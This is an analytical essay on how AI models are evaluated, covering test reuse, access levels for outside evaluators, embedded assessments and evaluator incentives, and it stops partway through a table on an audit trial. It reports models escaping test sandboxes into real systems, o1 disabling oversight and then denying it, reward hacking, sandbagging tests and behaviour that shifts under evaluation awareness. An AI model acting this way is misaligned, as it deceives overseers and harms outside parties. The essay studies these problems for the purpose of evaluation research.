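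A diagnostic test can become a release test with the same questions. Suppose the team collects 50 questions about children's doses that the model got wrong, adjusts the training, and sees the score rise from zero to 45. A manager then makes 90% on these questions a condition of release. The questions were good for finding the fault, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model. Some of the original failures were probably chance, so the score might have risen somewhat without any change to the model. The engineers also aimed their fixes at these questions.

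Koyejo points out that an error made during development normally harms users only if the team also misses it when deciding whether to release the model. That check is much weaker if the team uses the same questions to guide training and to decide on release. The team can avoid this by keeping a separate set of questions for the release decision that the engineers never see.

### What the developer has that outsiders lack

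A developer can search its training data for the test questions, whereas an outsider usually has to infer contamination from the model's answers. The developer can also test models that nobody else knows about, and so detect improvements that anyone limited to released models would miss. In August 2026 Anthropic assessed an unreleased model it called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, up from 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

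Developers can also remove a model's safeguards. If a model refuses a harmful request, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have carried out the request. For a test of simulated influence campaigns, Anthropic therefore used a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

The most striking advantage is in records and computing power. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off. It found three in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found nothing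 of similar severity beyond the four incidents known by then. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, including those of the fourth incident, and Anthropic discovered the gap only when it was gathering material for outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

Records of ordinary use are valuable too, but they can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing of Claude Fable 5.2 than they had with Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed misuse, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but checking that requires a separate test with determined attempts at misuse.

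### What weakens the results for everyone else

A company that fails its own model delays its revenue and may let a competitor release first. People who read the published score can't tell whether a worse score would have stopped the release. Setting a threshold before testing helps, as Gekker and colleagues advise, but the developer usually sets the threshold too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes changes to two of the company's thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. There can be good reasons for such changes, since a threshold written for weaker models may turn out to measure the wrong thing, but the company changing the threshold would also have to act if a model crossed it.

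Developers also choose what to compare a new model with. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its assessment partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already rated as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying behaviour. Relying on an earlier assessment saves work, but any error in it carries over to the new one. Within weeks, Anthropic had become less confident about the risk from its models in general.

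Reusing a test can inflate a score even when the developer is honest. Suppose a team tests 20 checkpoints on the 200 dose questions, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. If chance affects each score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average, so a team that reports that score will overstate the checkpoint's accuracy by about five points. The real effect is usually smaller because checkpoints of one model make many of the same mistakes. Recht and colleagues also found little sign that years of tuning had overfitted models to the ImageNet test set. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions would remove this inflation, but outsiders often can't tell whether the developer did so.

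Readers usually can't repeat the test either. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card had described a grading change that the company had not yet made when it produced the published scores. Readers would have had great difficulty noticing the error because the benchmark ran on an internal version of the software. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers depended on the company to find the mistake.

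### From test to release: Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In the system card, the company rated the risk of dangerous misaligned behaviour as low. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

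One of the tests behind this rating used a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often the model used outside credentials or files. Pogorelec reports that it did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Kane's four steps help show what these figures support. Scoring is fairly simple, since the model either used something from outside or did not. Generalisation depends on the number of scenarios. With only 100 per model, the margin of error on the difference between 39% and 3.1% would be about ten points, so the improvement over Mythos 5 is very unlikely to be chance. Even 1,000 scenarios per model would leave a margin of about 1.5 points on the 0.2-point difference from Opus 5.5, far too wide to show which of the two behaves better.

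Extrapolating to real use is much harder. The 3.1% may be too high, because a weakened sandbox offers openings that a well-built one would not. It may also be too low, because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

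Anthropic also looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model. In a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, an investigator with tools for reading its internal activity examined the transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

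A rough calculation shows why the objection matters. In the worst case, the model never misbehaved when it recognised a test, and the whole 3.1% came from the remaining scenarios. If it recognised 43% of the scenarios as tests, its rate in the others would be 3.1 / 0.57, or about 5.4%, which is still far below 39%. But AISI found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which would make the rate 3.1 / 0.04, or about 78%. Neither the 43% nor the 96% comes from the sandbox test, and considering the possibility of a test is different from acting on it, so the resulting rates are worst-case limits rather than estimates. To narrow them, Anthropic would have to measure how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

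The last step is from the test to the rating. In June 2026 Anthropic rated Mythos 5 "very low". By the time it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had changed the rating to "low", explaining that disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mythos 5.2 kept that rating. Mythos 5, with a sandbox rate of 39%, therefore initially received a more favourable rating than a model with a rate of 3.1%.

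This is less contradictory than it looks, because the rating depends on a much longer argument. The August *Risk Report* sets out that argument as eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the company's precautions would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment, and that it has considered the right threats. Setting out the claims this way is close to what Kane asked testers to do, and it lets critics challenge a particular step. Because the sandbox result is only part of the argument, it can strengthen or weaken the case for "low" but can't establish it.

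The threshold decisions involved just as much judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an exercise in which people used the model for demanding scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

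Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. For Opus 5.5 in September, the company had cited internal measures that showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. Because the estimate is so close to two, whether the threshold has been crossed may depend on how the company defines and measures the speed-up. As an outside check on the model's abilities, METR (2026) tested an early version and thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research.

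### How developers' reports compare with outsiders'

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader view of how developers report their tests than one company's system card can. It covers 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. The researchers looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

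Each topic received a score from 0 to 3. A report that didn't mention the topic scored 0, and a vague statement that the company checks for it scored 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method scored 2. A score of 3 required enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context. For the two cost topics, the scale was adapted to cover information such as hardware and energy use. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

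The gaps varied by topic:

- Sensitive content received the most consistent coverage from both groups. One interviewee explained that companies worry about damage to their reputation and treat toxic output as a corporate risk.
- Coverage of bias became thinner over time. Meta reported it in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.
- Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta still averaged 2.75 on this topic across its releases, whereas Anthropic and Mistral scored zero.
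- Privacy scores were low for most developers, which Reuel and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of reliable methods.
- Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders published almost nothing on them.

The overall difference probably exaggerates how much better outsiders are. The researchers included a developer's report because it described a new model, and they scored it zero on every topic it left out. They included outside papers largely because a search for one of the seven topics had found them, and they kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper about bias will usually describe its bias test in more detail than a general release document. The scores also measure how fully a source reported a test, not how sound the test was, so a thorough account of a bad test could score 3. Some of the researchers had contributed to models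 or evaluations in the sample, although the team applied the same procedure to all of them.

The decline in environmental reporting is harder to excuse, since companies had already shown that they could do it. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers and heard that incentives were part of the reason. One interviewee said that evaluations often happen only when they help sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulation. Another said that companies had stopped reporting on the environment to avoid looking bad. Ten people are too few to show how common these motives are, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

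### Do outsiders know enough to test well?

Developers can argue that outsiders lack the knowledge and infrastructure to test powerful models properly. The four cybersecurity incidents support this argument. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. A badly built test of a powerful model can therefore harm uninvolved people as well as produce a misleading score.

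But developers' own safeguards around testing have failed too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began its investigation after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw and then reached another company's systems. Secure test environments are difficult for anyone to build, including developers.

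Knowledge also favours developers in some tests and outsiders in others. Developers know more about how to draw out a model's strongest performance, which matters most when they are checking whether it has reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint safety tests by organisations such as METR and AISI, so their comparison does not show whether outsiders match developers at that work. They note that testing a finished product requires knowledge of its setting that model developers often lack. A hospital pharmacist, for example, is better placed than an AI engineer to notice that the dose test leaves out patients with kidney disease.

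Outsiders already publish detailed results on bias and unequal performance using public models. To study energy use and moderators' pay, they need information more than skill. Developers or their suppliers hold the necessary facts, such as how much computing power a model used and how many people labelled its data. One developer complained to Reuel and colleagues that some computing suppliers would not even give a data centre's postcode, which made it hard to work out the environmental impact of the electricity.

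## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

An outside evaluator can test only what it can reach, and for most leading models the developer decides how much that is. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that most outside evaluators of these models had only black-box access, and that this was too little for a rigorous audit. With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model prompts and read its answers but cannot look inside it. White-box access lets the evaluator study the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results. Apollo Research, which took part in the work, explains in its summary, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that looking inside a model can help an evaluator understand why it behaves as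 it does. That gives more confidence in a claim that the model is safe than good answers alone.

Evaluators now need finer distinctions than these three, partly because newer models write out their reasoning and work as agents inside the companies that build them.

### Seven levels of access

The table runs roughly from what anyone can get to what developers guard most closely.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
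|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product refuses most direct requests for help with a cyberattack | The model lacks the skill to help |
| A version without safeguards | The model can give a novice useful help with a cyberattack | The released product would give that help |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written working) | The model wrote that it was probably in a test | The model had no thoughts about testing that it left out |
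| Fine-tuning (further training on examples the evaluator chooses) | Someone with a given budget could train the model to stop refusing | The unaltered model would behave this way |
| Weights and internals (the model's parameters and its activity as it works) | The model's internal activity shows signs that it recognises a test | Training rewarded the model for recognising tests |
| Training records and checkpoints | Training did not reward the model for deceiving its graders | Staff would notice if the model deceived them in daily use |
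| Staff and procedures | Staff review the warnings that the monitoring system raises | The same procedures will be enough for the next model |

Access to the public product is enough for many purposes. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), guidance from a US government agency, notes that outsiders can do some kinds of evaluation without the developer's help. A hospital, for example, can run the dose test this way on a product it might buy.

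Evaluators testing for dangerous knowledge usually need a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the company gave specialists a model that answers any request and asked them to try biological scenarios of their own. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Their scores were evidence about the model's knowledge, but not about how much of it a member of the public could get from the finished product.

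Fine-tuning lets an evaluator change what a model believes and see how its behaviour changes. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a forum post, proposes training a model to believe in a new law under which hacking an outside company leads to an investigation and possibly the model's deletion. If the model then stopped hacking, evaluators would learn something about its motives. However, the result might not apply to the original model, which is the one in use.

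Training records can help explain how a model came to behave as it does, which tests of the finished model leave open. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could read these sensitive records and publish only the conclusion. It also accepts that developers understand their own training runs far better than any outsider could.

Access to staff and live systems can reveal faults that have little to do with the model. In March 2026, METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks to test part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send prompts from outside would have been very unlikely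 to find it.

Evaluators don't have to go through these levels in order. An evaluator who wants to know whether staff respond to warnings may need interviews and incident records but not the model's weights.

The access an evaluator needs also depends on what it finds. Limited access can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe usually takes more. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a single pattern of attack that made GPT-5.5 give forbidden answers to the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. That showed the safeguards could fail, and nobody needed to look inside the model to confirm it. Finding nothing would have been harder to interpret, because someone with better tools might still have succeeded.

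### Evaluation awareness

As with Anthropic's sandbox test, evaluation awareness makes test results a weaker guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could use this awareness to appear harmless until its release. Adding more questions doesn't help if the model recognises all of them as tests. The evaluator has to find out whether the model recognised the test, or influence whether it does, and both usually require more access than sending prompts and reading answers. Access therefore affects the validity of the result as well as its level of detail.

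Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by creating a situation in which the model understood that a high score might get some of its knowledge removed or its release blocked. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But according to OpenAI, Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. These signs appeared in 52% of these samples and 0% of the comparison samples.

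The 0% suggests that something in the sandbagging scenario itself revealed that it was a test. If so, the scenario gave the model both a reason to underperform and a hint that someone was checking whether it would. The model's high scores could mean that it had no inclination to sandbag, or that it did its best because it suspected a test.

The remaining 48% of samples, which show no signs of suspicion, are more reassuring. If the same split holds for the third task, the model got fewer than 1% of such samples wrong, even if every wrong answer was among them. However, a model can suspect that it is being tested without writing that down, which weakens this argument.

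Comparisons of this kind become much less informative as awareness rises. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that AISI found a rate of 96% for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which leaves very few transcripts without signs of awareness. That figure and Apollo's 52% come from different models and tests, so they do not show a trend.

A simple calculation shows what such rates do to the evidence. Suppose an evaluator has 500 transcripts with no misbehaviour in any of them. If n of them show no sign of awareness, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate of misbehaviour in cases like those n is below

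1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 52% of the 500 transcripts show signs of awareness, n is 240 and the limit is about 1.2%. If 96% show signs, n is 20 and the limit rises to about 14%. The evaluator would then need 6,000 transcripts to get back to 1.2%.

A better approach is to change the model's awareness and measure the effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes such results from Apollo, which Hobbhahn leads. Removing awareness of the evaluation made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour less common. This is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious remarks because it shows that awareness can change what a model does. Hobbhahn also reports that awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in some experimental models.

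### What reasoning traces add

Apollo's earlier work shows how much an evaluator loses without reasoning traces. In Apollo's tests, OpenAI's o1 disabled an oversight mechanism and then denied having done so. Apollo had no access to the model's reasoning, so it asked the model to summarise it. These summaries are weak evidence of why o1 acted as it did, because they came from a model that had just denied its actions. OpenAI also warns in the o1 system card that the summaries may not match the reasoning behind the model's actions.

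Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo have been able to read the reasoning traces in their tests of OpenAI's models. Without the traces, Apollo would have had only the near-perfect sandbagging scores for GPT-5.5 and no sign of the model's suspicions.

Ability scores can also mislead when nobody reads the transcripts. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its first figure for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, or earning credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Counting only the legitimate successes reduced the estimate to about six hours, as OpenAI notes in its playbook. The first figure would have misled both a developer that wanted to know whether training had helped and an official worried about what the model could do alone.

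A trace records only what the model wrote. If the model writes "this may be a test," that suspicion may not have changed its next action. The model may also suspect a test without writing it down, which is why some evaluators also want access to its internal activity. Methods for reading that activity are imperfect too, but they give the evaluator a second source of evidence to compare with the trace.

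Reasoning traces may also become less useful over time. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy analysis, warns that competition could push developers towards models that do not reason in human-readable text. Much of what outsiders know about sandbagging comes from these traces, and they would lose that source even if their access stayed the same.

### Testing the final version or testing throughout

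Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a misaligned model could do serious harm while the developer is using it internally, long before release. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Third, models may detect that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

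In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The argument about timing is convincing, but it doesn't show that an evaluator working inside OpenAI would have prevented the incident. METR's work at Anthropic showed that such an evaluator can find weaknesses, but finding a weakness helps only if the company fixes it before a model exploits it. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, since it now does this kind of work.

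Testing before the final version has some precedent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. AISI has also suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life. It would test when a model surpasses the previous best during training, when a developer adds a feature such as web search to a released system, and when outside research makes it easier to get more capability from existing models.

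Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessment, because a company's internal systems change all the time and a review can soon be out of date. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, to investigate serious incidents as they happen, and to publish a detailed report at least every three months.

Test results for an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model, because further training can remove faults or create new ones. A hospital choosing a product needs tests of the version it will use, with its safeguards in place. But a regulator worried about how a company uses its own models needs evidence from before release, when there may be no final version to test.

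### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a time, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models, and Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

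| Organisation | What it will examine | What it will work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and fix problems | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |
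| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), and later OpenAI's monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A few models, at least one of them internal-only, with their reasoning traces, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

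Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is about 24 person-months, whereas METR's pilot at Anthropic took less than one. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that the developer would detect any reasoning about it. The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim, from training records for the first to reasoning traces for the last.

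The four assessments don't all serve the same audience. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. This is formative evaluation, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Apollo plans two public reports.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI divides audiences more sharply. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so the public will see only its findings on released models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. The committee and the public could therefore reach different conclusions from the same assessment.

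OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Both evaluators may say publicly how such limits affected their conclusions, so readers can at least see where the evidence is thin. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This delay can keep attackers from using an unrepaired weakness, but it also means the public learns about the problem later.

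### Is this the access OpenAI promised?

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. It can request more as its work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Other critics have focused on contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

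Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knew the arrangements well, but OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

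OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. In the accord, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which is a weaker commitment than the employee-like access Altman promised. On the terms announced so far, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, although Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and hopes it is a step towards that access.

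Whether an evaluator has enough access depends on the claim. Transluce is reviewing a set of tests, so it mainly needs the tests, the models and the transcripts, and it has asked for most of that. Apollo's third claim, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, is far more demanding. OpenAI's list of materials for the first stage of Apollo's work includes behaviour that monitoring systems have flagged. That can reveal attempts that OpenAI caught, but not how many the monitors missed. To support a claim that something never happened, Apollo would need a broad sample of unflagged internal activity.

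Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. But the company says it can't share everything publicly, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers have security reasons to limit access. An evaluator who works remotely needs login details that an attacker could steal. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker with deep enough access could copy a model's weights or remove its safety controls. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also want outsiders to examine more than a model's answers, and they discuss the safeguards such work would need if done remotely. Having evaluators work on site, on the company's own devices, removes some of the risk.

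Evaluators who work on a company's premises also see and overhear things unrelated to their assessment, and companies fear that trade secrets will reach competitors this way. Other industries manage similar risks by supervising visitors, checking what they take away and restricting where they can work next. In the United States, for example, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues note that under strict rules like these, an evaluator could pose less of a risk than an employee who is free to join a competitor immediately.

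Evaluators may also need to hide their test questions from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A leak could lead to contamination, and working on the developer's premises and devices could make leaks harder to prevent. OpenAI says it has offered some assessors an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data.

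A company that invites scrutiny also takes a legal risk. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on what had gone wrong. If embedded assessments stay voluntary, companies that agree to them could face lawsuits or embarrassment while those that refuse are protected. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing on procedures for confidentiality and publication, but accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since assessments are meant to find problems.

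The time this work takes may burden evaluators more than developers. Few organisations are qualified to do it, and anyone who spends months inside one company is unavailable to test other companies' models. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement, since they had only two short assessments to draw on.

The second of those assessments shows that an evaluator may gain little from working on site. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

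Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) promotes embedded evaluations but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies give their findings little weight. Access also supports a conclusion only when the evaluator knows what to look for. A person who reads 1,000 transcripts without a clear claim to test may learn less than one who reads 50 chosen to test a specific doubt. An evaluator with full access may still be unable to publish its findings, or may depend on the developer for income.

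### Checking the developer's work instead of repeating it

Sometimes an outside evaluator can contribute more by examining the developer's experiment than by running a new one. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download. It needed to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, so it tried to do this itself, training the model to be as dangerous as possible.

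OpenAI then asked outside assessors to review the work. Over several weeks, it gave them transcripts from the tests and details of the training method, and collected their recommendations. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to some of these. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

OpenAI argues for reviewing the method because the experiments needed computing infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. A weaker attempt by an outsider could easily have failed for lack of resources, and a reader might have mistaken that failure for evidence that the model was safe. Reviewing the method avoids that error.

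A review depends on what the developer chooses to show. Reviewers can notice that a training method is too weak or that a test leaves something out, but they can't easily detect a result that the developer recorded wrongly or an experiment that it never mentioned. The account of the gpt-oss review also comes from OpenAI itself. Other researchers could try the fine-tuning themselves once the gpt-oss weights were public. When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can make that check only if the developer gives them access.

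## Who pays the evaluator, and who controls what is published?

The developer usually decides which outside organisations can test a model before release. It may also pay for the work and approve the report. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have selected. "Entirely" is too strong, since academics often test released models without asking permission, but the criticism fairly describes much of the testing that needs more than public access.

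### How incentives bias honest work

Suppose a developer wants an outside report on the model from the dose test. Several teams of pharmacists could do the work well, but some use harder cases than others. The developer has read their earlier reports and hires a team whose tests models tend to pass. That team works carefully and reports exactly what it finds, but the result still flatters the model because the developer chose a team whose findings it could roughly predict.

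The hope of repeat work can affect an evaluator's judgement within a single evaluation. Evaluators often have to decide whether a strange transcript shows deception or confusion, or whether to call a weakness serious. Someone who wants to be invited back may settle each doubtful case in the developer's favour without noticing. This can happen even at a non-profit that refuses all fees, because it still can't test unreleased models if developers stop inviting it.

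Developers also control the timing. An evaluator that receives a model a week before release may have time to run its standard tests but not to follow up an odd result, and weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safer than it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of leading AI companies, presents outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate", and when testing is voluntary, the company decides what is appropriate.

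The choice of questions matters too. A company could commission five sound tests of biological and cyber risks and none of manipulation, and readers might mistake them for a complete safety check. Legislators can leave similar gaps. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

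A company with the right to approve a report can influence it without rejecting it, because an evaluator who expects an objection may soften a sentence before sending the draft.

### When every published report is accurate

Selective publication can mislead readers badly even if nobody softens anything. Suppose an acceptable model passes a certain kind of test 90% of the time and an unacceptable one passes 50% of the time. A reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. The developer then publishes reports from two evaluators who worked independently, and the model passed both tests. If there were no other tests, the odds that the model is acceptable are

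(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 3.24 to 1, or about 76%.

Now suppose the developer had actually commissioned four evaluators, and the model failed the two tests it left out. On all four results, the odds are

(0.9² × 0.1²) / 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.13 to 1, or about 11%.

Both published reports are correct in every detail, yet the reader concludes from them that a model is probably acceptable when the full evidence points strongly the other way. A reader who knew that four tests had begun could at least ask about the missing two. Developers could give readers this information by listing every evaluation they have commissioned before the results come in.

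Some arrangements make selective disclosure an explicit option. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, under which developers could have Scale AI test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale AI argues that this reduces the barriers to voluntary testing, and it may, since a company that fears embarrassment might otherwise avoid outside tests. But if the institute sees only the results that companies choose to share, it is in the same position as the reader described above.

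### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside auditor, whom they hired and paid themselves.

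The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system, and the rest continued under the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
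| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
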